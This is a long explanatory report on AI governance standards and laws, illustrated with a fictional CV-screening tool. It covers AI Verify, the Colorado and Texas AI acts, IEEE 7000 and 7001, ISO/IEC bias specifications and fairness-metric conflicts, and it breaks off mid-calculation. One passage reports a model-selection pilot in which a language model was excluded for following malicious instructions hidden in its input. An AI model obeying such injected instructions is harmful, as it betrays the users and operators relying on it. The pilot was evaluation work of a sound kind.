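| Identify the people and groups concerned | Consult affected communities on the correct definition of fairness | AI Verify marks its process as being for traditional AI only |
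| Review, document and measure sources of bias in training and test data | Test whether each group is represented in the training data | Fair representation removes only one source of bias |

The middle pair directs a company with a generative system to a check that AI Verify doesn't use for generative systems. The crosswalk matches two other NIST actions to the same check.

The last pair is the most instructive because neither item fully covers the other. Suppose Alder trains a language model on past CVs, with equal numbers from each group. Alder could readily tick AI Verify's box on representation, yet the model can still learn past recruiters' prejudice from those CVs. Alder would be more likely to notice this if it followed the NIST action, which covers differences in outcomes between groups and details that can indirectly reveal someone's group, such as dialect. However, AI Verify is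 firmer about what to do next. If a group is severely underrepresented, the company should resample its data or collect more.

A crosswalk can show that two documents cover the same topic and help Alder decide which of its existing files to check first. It can also expose a gap when an item in one document has no match in the other. But someone still has to read both items to determine whether evidence for one satisfies the other.

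*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's approach to recording how concepts in different cybersecurity and privacy documents relate. A summary by Cyber Compliance Watch lists relationships such as "identical", "equivalent", "supports" and "contrary". The AI Verify crosswalks put item numbers side by side without labelling the relationship. A "supports" label on the training data pair would have shown Alder that the two items were not interchangeable.

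Even labels wouldn't remove the larger differences that Dhiman identifies between AI frameworks. Matching a document's items to those in a law doesn't change the document's legal status or turn a framework for managing risk into a set of rules for a product.

### A legal defence in Colorado and Texas

Voluntary guidance can have legal effect if a law rewards companies for following it. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, did this. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company using such a system could show this care by having a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

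The Act also contained an affirmative defence, which lets a company escape liability even if it broke the law. A company could use it if it found and corrected the violation itself and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Under this law, Alder's internal audit and its corrections after the bad release could have helped it a great deal in court.

No company got to use the defence, because the Act was replaced before it took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court stayed enforcement in April during a lawsuit involving Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. Governor Jared Polis signed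 it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

The new law drops the duty of care, the mandatory risk programme, the annual impact assessment and the defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination and leaves that problem to existing discrimination law. Companies still have disclosure and record-keeping duties when software materially influences decisions about jobs, housing or credit. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Instead of a defence, companies get 60 days to correct a violation (Byte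 Back, 2026), whether or not they follow NIST's framework.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists Texas among the states whose safe harbours refer to NIST's framework. The Act prohibits companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes between groups isn't enough to prove intent. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

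A Texas court would find it hard to decide what substantial compliance means, because NIST made its suggestions voluntary and let organisations choose among them. If Alder had skipped the fairness actions, its lawyers could argue that NIST allowed this, while the attorney general could argue that skipping them defeated the framework's purpose. A completed AI Verify checklist might help the court, because each answer should refer to a dated document. EU law avoids some of this uncertainty by tying its presumption of conformity to specific standards.

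### Good practice or paperwork

The best argument for a checklist is that people forget things. A small employer with no fairness specialist may never have considered which groups to compare, or kept a record of which data trained which version of its model. AI Verify is free and prompts it to do both, and a compliance officer who knows nothing about machine learning can see which boxes are still empty. Because AI Verify has no pass mark, teams also have less reason to hide a "no", and managers can use an honest "no" to decide where to spend money.

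Critics can reply that a company can complete much of the list by writing documents. The evidence for AI Verify's check on training data is a strategy or set of procedures for checking whether the data is representative, so a company could have an excellent procedure and still have unrepresentative data. The toolkit tracks a team's progress through 85 criteria, and a team with a deadline can progress much faster by drafting policies than by retraining a model. A customer who receives the finished report, which runs to 71 pages in the sample version, may have trouble telling which of these the team did.

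Technical tests are harder to satisfy with documents alone, but they cover only three principles, and the owner chooses the fairness metric. The paperwork objection therefore seems strongest for accountability, where almost all the evidence is documents about the organisation. It is weaker for a fairness item such as 7.1.1, which at least produces a number that others can challenge.

In Singapore's largest published trial, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired companies that had deployed generative AI with specialist testers between March and May 2025. More than 30 organisations took part. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the pilot's purpose as developing norms for technical testing. The pilot shows that companies will let outsiders test working applications, which is encouraging. But it doesn't settle the argument, because it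 wasn't designed to compare teams that used the checklist with teams that didn't.

A checklist can reward paperwork less by including conditions that no amount of paperwork can offset. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) draws on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and several laws to build a method for choosing a language model for software engineering. The method scores models on weighted criteria but excludes any model that fails a knock-out condition. In a pilot with two models and 20 scenarios, one model scored 7.13 on a ten-point index, which might have been enough to get it chosen, but it was excluded because it had followed malicious instructions hidden in its input. The other model also failed a knock-out condition, because its provider processed data in Europe without showing that this met Brazilian data protection law. The researchers had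 to choose the conditions and weights themselves because NIST's framework sets no pass marks.

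## IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001: from stated values to requirements and transparency levels

NIST's framework leaves organisations to choose their own conditions and limits. IEEE 7000 sets out a way to make such choices, starting from what people value. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, describes it as a set of processes for considering ethical values while a team explores and develops a system's concept. The standard applies to products and services of every kind, including AI.

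IEEE 7000 took five years to write. According to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots before the seventh draft won approval in June 2021. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the standard's process step by step. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Winkler was a member, so they write as advocates.

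Before it starts, an organisation must be ready to involve a wide range of stakeholders, and its top management must be committed to ethical values and allow enough time and money for the work. A "Value Lead", who knows moral philosophy and a fair amount of engineering, guides the project but isn't in charge of ethics, because managers and engineers are supposed to share that responsibility.

### From a remark to a value

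Suppose Alder had followed IEEE 7000 before it built its CV-screening tool. The first process explores the context in which people will use the system and produces a "concept of operations", a description of how the system will work in practice. Alder's would describe how applicants upload their CVs, the tool selects some applicants for interview, and the rest get an automatic rejection.

Alder also has to decide whose views to seek, and this is the first step that requires judgement. Rejected applicants have little reason to return Alder's calls, so a team in a hurry might interview only recruiters and recent hires, who have the least reason to complain.

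Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to meet the people affected before reading any published list of principles. They describe students who analysed an indoor location-tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group hadn't read the list but had visited the shop, where customers cared most about getting help on the spot and would share their location in return. The example is a good argument for visiting the people affected, but it can't show that the list biased the first group, because the two groups differed both in what they had read and in whom they had met.

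In the second process, the team and the stakeholders answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism:** Which values would the system help or harm if a great many people used it?
- **Virtue ethics:** How would it affect people's character in the long run?
- **Duty ethics:** Which principles do the team members think society must not lose, and does the system affect them?

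Where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the standard encourages a fourth question.

One rejected applicant tells Alder's interviewer, "I spent a weekend on that application and got the rejection four minutes after I sent it." The Value Lead has to decide which value this remark expresses. If the complaint is about timing, Alder can delay the email until the next morning, which is easy but slightly dishonest. If it is about dignity, Alder has to work out what it owes someone whose CV no human has read. The Value Lead chooses dignity, but another Value Lead might reasonably have chosen honesty.

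Dignity is now a "core value", the standard's term for a value that is central to the system and that people want for its own sake. The team also needs its "value qualities", the ways people would experience dignity, or the lack of it, in this setting. The interviews suggest two: a person considers the application, and the applicant learns how Alder reached its decision. The team then looks in law and philosophy for qualities that the stakeholders missed. It adds a chance to challenge the decision, because EU data-protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions. The team records the results as a list of core values, each with its qualities.

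### From a value to a test

Spiekermann and Winkler report that in three case studies each stakeholder named between 16 and 19 values on average. The team groups these values into clusters, which executives and stakeholder representatives then rank. Alder has four clusters: equal treatment, dignity, speed and privacy. The ranking sets the priorities for development and also serves as a record.

In the third process, the team turns each pair of a core value and a value quality into an "ethical value requirement". This can be a technical requirement or an instruction to the organisation, such as to hire more staff. The team enters each requirement in the Value Register, a numbered record that links values to the features that serve them. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend precise wording and, where possible, measurable thresholds for testing or certifying the system later.

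In the fourth process, risk-based design, the team identifies what could stop the system from fulfilling each requirement and chooses a control for each threat. If a critical value such as health is at stake, or a regulator demands an impact assessment, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the remaining risk.

For dignity, Alder's register might read:

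| Link in the chain | Alder's entry | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | 2. Dignity | Interpreting the remark |
| Value quality | 2.1 A person considers the application | Deciding which qualities matter |
| Ethical value requirement | 2.1.1 A recruiter gives every rejected applicant who asks a fresh decision within ten working days, with a reason that refers to her CV | Setting the deadline and reviewing only on request |
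| Threat | 2.1.1.1 The recruiter sees the tool's verdict and repeats it | Deciding which threats are realistic |
| System requirement (control) | 2.1.1.1.1 The review screen hides the tool's verdict until the recruiter has recorded a decision | Choosing a sufficient control |
| Test | In a quarterly sample of 50 requests, at least 48 meet the deadline, and the log shows no recruiter opening the verdict early | Setting the pass mark |

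Reviewing rejections only on request is a compromise to save time. The tool rejects 255 of the 400 applicants in the original example, so spending ten minutes on each rejection would take a recruiter more than forty hours. But the compromise favours applicants who are confident enough to ask.

Although "dignity" is a vague word, an auditor can check the last row without holding any opinion about it, and can follow the numbers from the hidden verdict back to the value behind it. Alder could still pass the test every quarter with reviews so curt that applicants feel worse than before. The register should help here too, because it stays in use after launch. If the tool doesn't deliver a value quality as planned, the team can record the failure and repeat the analysis.

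IEEE 7000 also includes a process for managing transparency, which covers how the organisation tells stakeholders about the way it handles their values. Alder could write to the applicants it interviewed to explain how it ranked dignity and describe the review it created. It would keep the letter as a record and would have to judge how much to reveal about values it ranked low.

This openness is mostly about the design. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the EU AI Act. IEEE 7000 was the only one that didn't connect transparency with explaining a particular output, such as one applicant's rejection. It was also the only one not written mainly for AI.

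The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy, according to the summary of the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition. Alder has "equal treatment" on its list, but still has to decide whether that means equal selection rates or equal true positive rates. IEEE covers bias in another standard, IEEE 7003.

### Who controls the ranking

A company can follow every step and still put speed first. Alder's register would then give a complete and accurate record of how its values led to requirements, but dignity would rank last, and the only requirement derived from it would be a more polite email.

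Spiekermann and Winkler reply that the standard restricts the ranking with seven criteria. Stakeholders have to agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation must not treat people merely as a means, and its leaders must be able to take responsibility for the priorities. The priorities also have to fit its business mission and any ethical principles it has published. The last two criteria cover the environment and existing ethical guidelines. Laws and human rights agreements count as outside expectations, so the fashion shop would have to rank privacy high enough to comply with the law even if its customers cared more about helpfulness. They add that the process doesn't trade core values off against one another, so a value shouldn't be dropped because it ranks low.

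The reply is convincing where the law already protects a value, but in those cases the protection comes mostly from the law. For everything else, the company's own people apply the criteria. Leaders judge the priorities by their "own personal maxims", and a manager may sincerely believe that a fast answer is the kindest one. Stakeholder representatives could disagree, but the company has a large say in choosing them. IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) also describes conforming projects as balancing limits on time and budget against long-term values, which a company could use to justify spending less on dignity.

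The privacy example also fits poorly with the idea of starting from stakeholders. The team keeps published principles out of the interviews, then uses them to correct the findings. The resulting ranking may well be right, but the customers' preferences didn't decide it.

IEEE 7000 still gives affected people a larger role than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It also leaves a record of how values were ranked, so if Alder ranks speed above dignity, anyone with access to the register can see this and ask Alder's leaders why.

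### What happened when teams used it

The published applications come largely from people who helped to develop the method. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), which appeared before the standard was final, Spiekermann and Winkler report that innovation-management students applied the method's ethical questions to a Viennese telemedicine start-up's platform, one of four case studies. The students found 54 distinct ways in which the platform could violate values and 63 values that it could promote. But a telemedicine company whose business purpose was already fixed showed limited willingness to change its mission in response. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that teams should start the process as early as possible.

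The second case is Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people. In a debriefing interview, its chief technology officer estimated that the method brings an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". He said he would use it again, especially because it favours stakeholders over the usual "founder-mentality". This is encouraging, but the figure is one person's estimate, and Spiekermann conducted the interview. The figure also describes only how people design, not which features of Yoma changed or whether its users were better off.

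Spiekermann and Winkler also cite three case studies in which the method detected ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development did. Even if the figure is exact, it counts only the harms listed, and a team may prevent all of them or none. A long list can also make the most important harms harder to see. A more useful study would compare similar systems built with and without IEEE 7000 by counting complaints or overturned decisions after launch.

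The changes can be expensive. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the process often leads to a different technical architecture. It also requires partners who will give access to their systems, so a company may have to drop a preferred supplier or build a component itself. If the company hosting Alder's tool refused to let anyone see the logs, for example, Alder couldn't run the test in the last row of its register.

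### Five audiences and a scale from 0 to 5

One value quality on Alder's list is that applicants learn how Alder reached its decision. Under IEEE 7000, Alder decides how much to tell them, whereas IEEE 7001 provides a scale of transparency levels. IEEE (2022) published IEEE 7001 in March 2022, and anyone can read it for free. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains the need for the standard using the example of driverless cars, whose data recorders had shown investigators what went wrong but not why.

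*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. Under this definition, transparency depends on the audience. A wiring diagram might be ideal for an engineer but useless to a frightened patient with a care robot.

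The draft therefore has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Level 0 means no transparency, and 5 is the highest level. Winfield and colleagues give simplified versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that can replay the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
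| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

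Each level describes something an assessor can check for. Level 1 covers what a well-designed system would already have had in 2021. The higher levels are harder to reach, and some called for techniques that researchers were still developing. The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 3 must also meet levels 1 and 2. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may supply the interactive guide instead of the manual.

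A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and they want companies to report the result for every group. They suggest using an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels a system needs.

P7001 is called a process standard because it doesn't specify how to build transparency features. But an assessor mainly examines a particular system and its documents, so a claimed transparency level gives more information about the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

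### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues illustrate a transparency assessment with RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear that chats with children, recognises faces through its camera eyes and can crawl. An earlier risk assessment had found that the bear kept no record of events, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added a data recorder.

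| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and how the makers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data logging system |
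| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

To test the claim about accident investigators, an assessor could speak to the bear, press its paw, let it crawl across a room and then open the log. The log should contain the sounds, the touch and the motor movements, with the correct times. Because the levels are cumulative, the assessor would also have to replay a recording of the room, and the claim of level 2 would fail if either the log entries or the recording were missing.

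Level 3 would require the log to follow an existing open or industry standard and include high-level decisions, such as the decision to start crawling. If a parent tripped over the bear on the stairs, investigators with a level 2 log could establish that the bear crawled there at 4:02, but they would have to infer why.

A company can also use the scales before it builds anything. In another fictional example, nextVac plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It records that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. Giving a reason for what a system leaves out is one of the best ideas in the draft, because a reader can challenge that reason.

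Both examples are invented, and both are easier to assess than a CV-screening tool based on a neural network. An assessor can easily confirm that such a tool has a "why" function. But the definition also requires the answers to be honest, and checking that means knowing the real cause of each decision, which often nobody does. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are a particular challenge. They also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and note that explanations can expose private information, such as details about the child who owns the bear.

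### ISO/IEC 12792 and the European draft

IEEE 7001 grades transparency, while ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, classifies the information an organisation might disclose. Its taxonomy covers the system's context, the system itself, its model and its datasets. For the CV-screening tool, the context category includes labour practices, and the system category includes the uses Alder rules out. The model category covers the features the tool extracts from a CV, and the dataset category covers where the training CVs came from and their known biases.

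The taxonomy is useful when a buyer and a supplier need to know they mean the same thing by "limitations". It describes which information matters to which stakeholders, but it has no scale like the one in IEEE 7001, so two companies could both use it properly and disclose very different amounts. One of its stated purposes is to provide a basis for more specific transparency standards.

The European draft prEN 18229-2 should be more demanding. The summary of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it contains requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed it as under development. The project page of the German standards institute DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives January 2027 as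 the date of the German draft edition. Following the text brings no presumption of conformity until the EU cites a final version in its Official Journal.

The part numbers have changed, which can confuse readers. An earlier plan put logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1, and guidance from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, refers to that version. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from the Serbian standards institute, combined transparency and oversight in Part 3. Transparency is now Part 2 and oversight is Part 3, although DIN's page still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency.

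Part 1, on logging, is further ahead and gives some idea of the style. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in the version sent out for comment in May 2026, requires the provider to determine how much traceability suits the system's purpose. It describes traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, so that an authority or the provider can check it. Rejected applicants have no role in that check. The part on transparency could still be more useful to them, but it is written for the companies that supply AI, whose most direct audience is the employers who buy it.

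Outsiders also have trouble following how the committees write these standards. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What a rejected applicant could do with the information

OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for transparency so that people can challenge outcomes, which is a demanding aim. The IEEE 7001 scales do little to help a rejected applicant do this. The users of Alder's tool are its recruiters. Genovesi and colleagues cite job candidates as a typical example of people affected by a system they don't use, and the closest IEEE 7001 category for them is the general public and bystanders.

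For that group, level 1 in the draft requires the system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. An applicant would learn that software had screened her CV and perhaps what it had stored. This is useful because people can't object to software they don't know about. But the functions that answer "why" and "what if" are on the users' scale, so the recruiter can ask why the tool rejected her, but the applicant can't. She also can't ask what it would have done if she had two more years' experience, which is probably what she would most like to know.

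Alder could also choose to offer applicants those functions. Suppose the tool's explanation to an applicant is that she has no recent experience, when it misread the dates on her CV. She now understands the decision and has good grounds to contest it, but she also needs someone who will listen and has the power to reverse it. The requirement that Alder derived from dignity provides such a person, which no level of disclosure does. However, another company could follow IEEE 7000 without ever writing such a requirement.

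Even a correct explanation of her own case might not show her that the tool disadvantages her group. If the tool rejects people for career gaps, and such gaps are more common in Group B, each rejected applicant from Group B can receive a true reason and see nothing unusual in it. To suspect discrimination, she would need to know the two groups' selection rates. The levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for the general public don't include those figures.

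## Bias standards: ISO/IEC TS 12791 and the European draft prEN 18283

Alder can't tell applicants the two groups' selection rates unless it has compared the groups, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require it to make that comparison. ISO and IEC cover such comparisons in separate documents on bias. Their 2021 technical report, TR 24027, is a reference work without requirements. According to Smith's *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023), it defines 23 types of bias and describes ways to assess and treat them. One type is automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion and ignore correct information from elsewhere.

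ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, first published in October 2024, builds on that report and does contain requirements. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard.

### From at-risk groups to monitoring

The final draft of TS 12791, which went to a vote in June 2024, follows a system through five stages:

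| Stage | Examples of requirements ("shall") | Examples of recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Identify stakeholders, document the risks of bias, set acceptance criteria | Deal with bias in contracts with suppliers |
| Design and development | Document the reasons for the choice of input features | Check that people who label data don't introduce bias |
| Verification and validation | Test the data, the model and the whole system | Test with realistic users in realistic conditions |
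| Operation | Write and follow a plan for keeping treatments effective | Consider human oversight and redress |
| Disposal | None | Keep data and documents for later investigations |

An at-risk group is a set of stakeholders whom unwanted bias could harm. Alder would list Group B, and perhaps applicants writing in a second language. It would also have to consider groups that its data doesn't label. A CV rarely states the applicant's ethnic origin, but a school or postcode can reveal it, and a model can learn to use such details as a proxy for it.

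To check for this, Alder needs to know who belongs to which group. The specification gives the example of a credit-rating system whose developer keeps gender out of the training data but collects it separately, so that testers can compare men with women. If a group is identifiable from the available data, the organisation must supply this kind of group label.

Alder must set its acceptance criteria before it evaluates the tool, and must justify them in writing. Criteria for the tool's outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum false negative rate. The criteria concern "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results. If correctness differs between groups, Alder must explain the difference and make the information available to "relevant stakeholders". This is an advance on ISO/IEC 42001, which contains no such duty. But selection rates don't measure correctness,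 so Alder could report that the tool is about equally accurate for both groups without telling applicants how much the groups' selection rates differ.

Testing starts with the data. For each at-risk group, Alder measures whether its CVs have more missing entries than other people's, whether the group resembles the applicants Alder expects, and how many of its members the recruiters labelled as qualified. The specification warns against assuming that human labels are good, and suggests having several people label the same cases. If Alder finds bias in the training data, it must consider adjusting the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats two questions as still open: which biases in data lead to discriminatory models, and what evidence would show that a company has made enough effort to find them. An auditor therefore has little basis for judging whether Alder measured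 the right things.

Next, Alder runs the model on separate test data and compares the results between groups. The data must include extreme cases from each group, such as a CV with a forty-year career or one with no formal schooling. Alder must also test the whole system, because people can add bias that the model doesn't have. For instance, if the recruiters' screen shows selected applicants in green, recruiters may stop reading the other CVs.

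After launch, Alder must follow its written plan and repeat its tests when the plan's criteria are met. Those criteria could include a new region or a new source of applicants. Alder is advised only to *consider* monitoring for bias during operation. It must treat the risks it identifies, but no clause expressly forbids it from releasing a tool that has missed its acceptance criteria.

### Systems outside the specification

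TS 12791 covers only classification, which sorts cases into categories, and regression, which predicts a number. It covers the CV-screening tool whether the tool selects applicants or scores them from 0 to 100. If Alder also uses a language model to summarise CVs for recruiters, the specification does not cover the summaries, even though an applicant could miss out on an interview because a summary omits her best job.

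The final draft does have one sentence on testing generative systems, and it suggests benchmarks and counterfactual prompts. Alder could submit the same CV twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's, and compare the two summaries.

IEEE 7003-2024, the IEEE standard on algorithmic bias, is broader. It applies to algorithmic systems in general, so it would cover both the summaries and a handwritten rule that rejects anyone without a degree. It adds a "bias profile", in which an organisation records, throughout a system's life, the biases it looked for, what it decided and why. It also covers setting and communicating the limits within which a system is meant to work, and preventing users from misreading its outputs. For example, a recruiter might take a score of 80 as an 80% chance that the applicant would do the job well, when it means only that her CV resembles those of people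 Alder hired before. Like TS 12791, IEEE 7003 leaves the organisation to decide how much difference between groups is acceptable.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

An organisation that tries to avoid the choice by satisfying every measure will usually fail, for a reason that takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a group has n applicants and a share p of them are qualified. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The tool then selects n·p·TPR qualified people and n·(1 − p)·FPR unqualified people. Precision is the qualified number divided by the total, and n cancels out:

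precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

In the CV-screening example, TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.1 for both groups. But p is 0.5 in Group A and 0.25 in Group B, so precision is 0.4 / 0.45 = 89% for Group A and 0.2 / 0.275 = 73% for Group B.

The cause is easier to see if one divides the qualified people selected by the unqualified people selected:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

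The last fraction is 8 for both groups. Group A has one qualified applicant for each unqualified one, so the tool selects eight qualified people for each unqualified person. Group B has three unqualified applicants for each qualified one, so the tool selects only 8 / 3, or about 2.7, qualified people for each unqualified person. If the groups have the same TPR and FPR, their precision can match only when p is also the same. The exceptions are a tool that never selects an unqualified person, which has 100% precision for everyone, and a tool that never selects a qualified person, which would be useless.

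Researchers established this conflict in two papers after an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, explained how both could be true by rearranging the formula:

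FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

This gives a group's false positive rate (FPR) once the other quantities are fixed. If Alder wants to raise Group B's precision to 89% while keeping its TPR at 80%, it has to lower the group's FPR to 3.3% by selecting five unqualified people instead of 15. An unqualified applicant from Group A would then be three times as likely to get an interview as one from Group B.

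Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give people a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a score of 70%, about 70% are qualified, whatever their group.
- Qualified people have the same average score in every group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in every group.

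A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of qualified people. It can come very close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those cases.

### Better tools and larger gaps

Selection rates conflict with the other measures even more stubbornly. A group's selection rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, so when TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the gap between Groups A and B is

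0.25 × (TPR − FPR)

where 0.25 is the difference in their qualified shares. With the original tool, that makes 17.5 percentage points. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the tool selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones.

If Alder's engineers reduce the tool's FPR to 2% for both groups, the precision gap shrinks from 16 points to less than five, but the gap in selection rates grows from 17.5 to 19.5 points. With a perfect tool, the gap in selection rates would reach 25 points. A critic who cares about precision would therefore welcome the improvement, while one who cares about selection rates would object to it.

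Therefore, when the share of qualified people differs between groups, no process can deliver a useful tool that is equal on all these measures. Audits, impact assessments and better training data don't remove this mathematical limit. A good process can require somebody to choose a measure, record the reasons and find out who is worse off as a result.

It can also test whether the qualified shares really differ, which may matter more. If a second set of recruiters found that 100 of Group B's applicants were qualified instead of 50, the groups' shares would match and the conflict would disappear. But the tool, which selects 55 people from Group B, would then have a true positive rate of at most 55% for that group, far below the 80% in Alder's records.

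### The European draft and its bias profile

The European draft standard prEN 18283 requires companies to confront this choice. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, opened it for public comment in October 2026. It is meant to add detail to Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to look for harmful biases in their data and deal with them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, cites prEN 18283 as a normative reference, so a company that wants to conform to the dataset standard will also have to apply at least parts of the bias standard.

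Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what the draft prEN 18283 requires of providers, the companies that develop AI systems. A provider starts with the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age, and identifies the groups at risk. For each risk, it chooses a measure and justifies the choice. It sets its error tolerances before testing. All of this goes into a bias profile, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

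Alder would probably choose the true positive rate for the risk that the tool overlooks qualified people in Group B. It might also worry that recruiters will stop trusting the tool's recommendations for Group B if too many of the people recommended prove unsuitable. Precision fits that risk better. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other, so Alder would need tolerances wide enough for one tool to meet both. According to Napolitano, the draft accepts that a provider can't optimise every measure at once.

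Fixing the tolerances early is a sensible protection, because otherwise Alder could choose its measure after seeing the results, as it could under AI Verify. TS 12791 also requires criteria in advance. Under both documents, though, the rule works only if the criteria were set before any testing. A developer who has tried out the tool informally for months already knows roughly which measures it will pass, so an auditor should compare the date of the bias profile with the earliest test logs.

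The scope also leaves an opening for companies to defend bias that they specified. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) similarly describes it as addressing bias that these companies don't intend. If Alder's specification told the tool to reject anyone with a career gap of more than two years, many mothers would be excluded. Alder might argue that the tool was working as specified. Discrimination law could still make the rule unlawful, but it would be better if the final standard explicitly ruled out this argument.

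### Showing that a gap is small enough

According to Napolitano, the draft sets up tests so that a provider has to show that a system is acceptable, rather than someone else having to show that it isn't. Placing the burden of proof on the provider changes the results of the tests.

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the groups do not differ, and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely were it true. With little data, few results are unlikely enough to reject it, so a company can pass more easily by testing less. An equivalence test, one common way to reverse the burden of proof, starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, and the company passes only if the data rule this out.

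Testers calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within the tolerance. They use 90% because this leaves 5% at each end, so a tool whose real gap is exactly at the limit has only about a 5% chance of passing by luck.

Suppose the tolerance is ten percentage points in either direction. In the original example, the tool selects 80% of the 100 qualified people in Group A and 80% of the 50 in Group B. The standard error of the difference is

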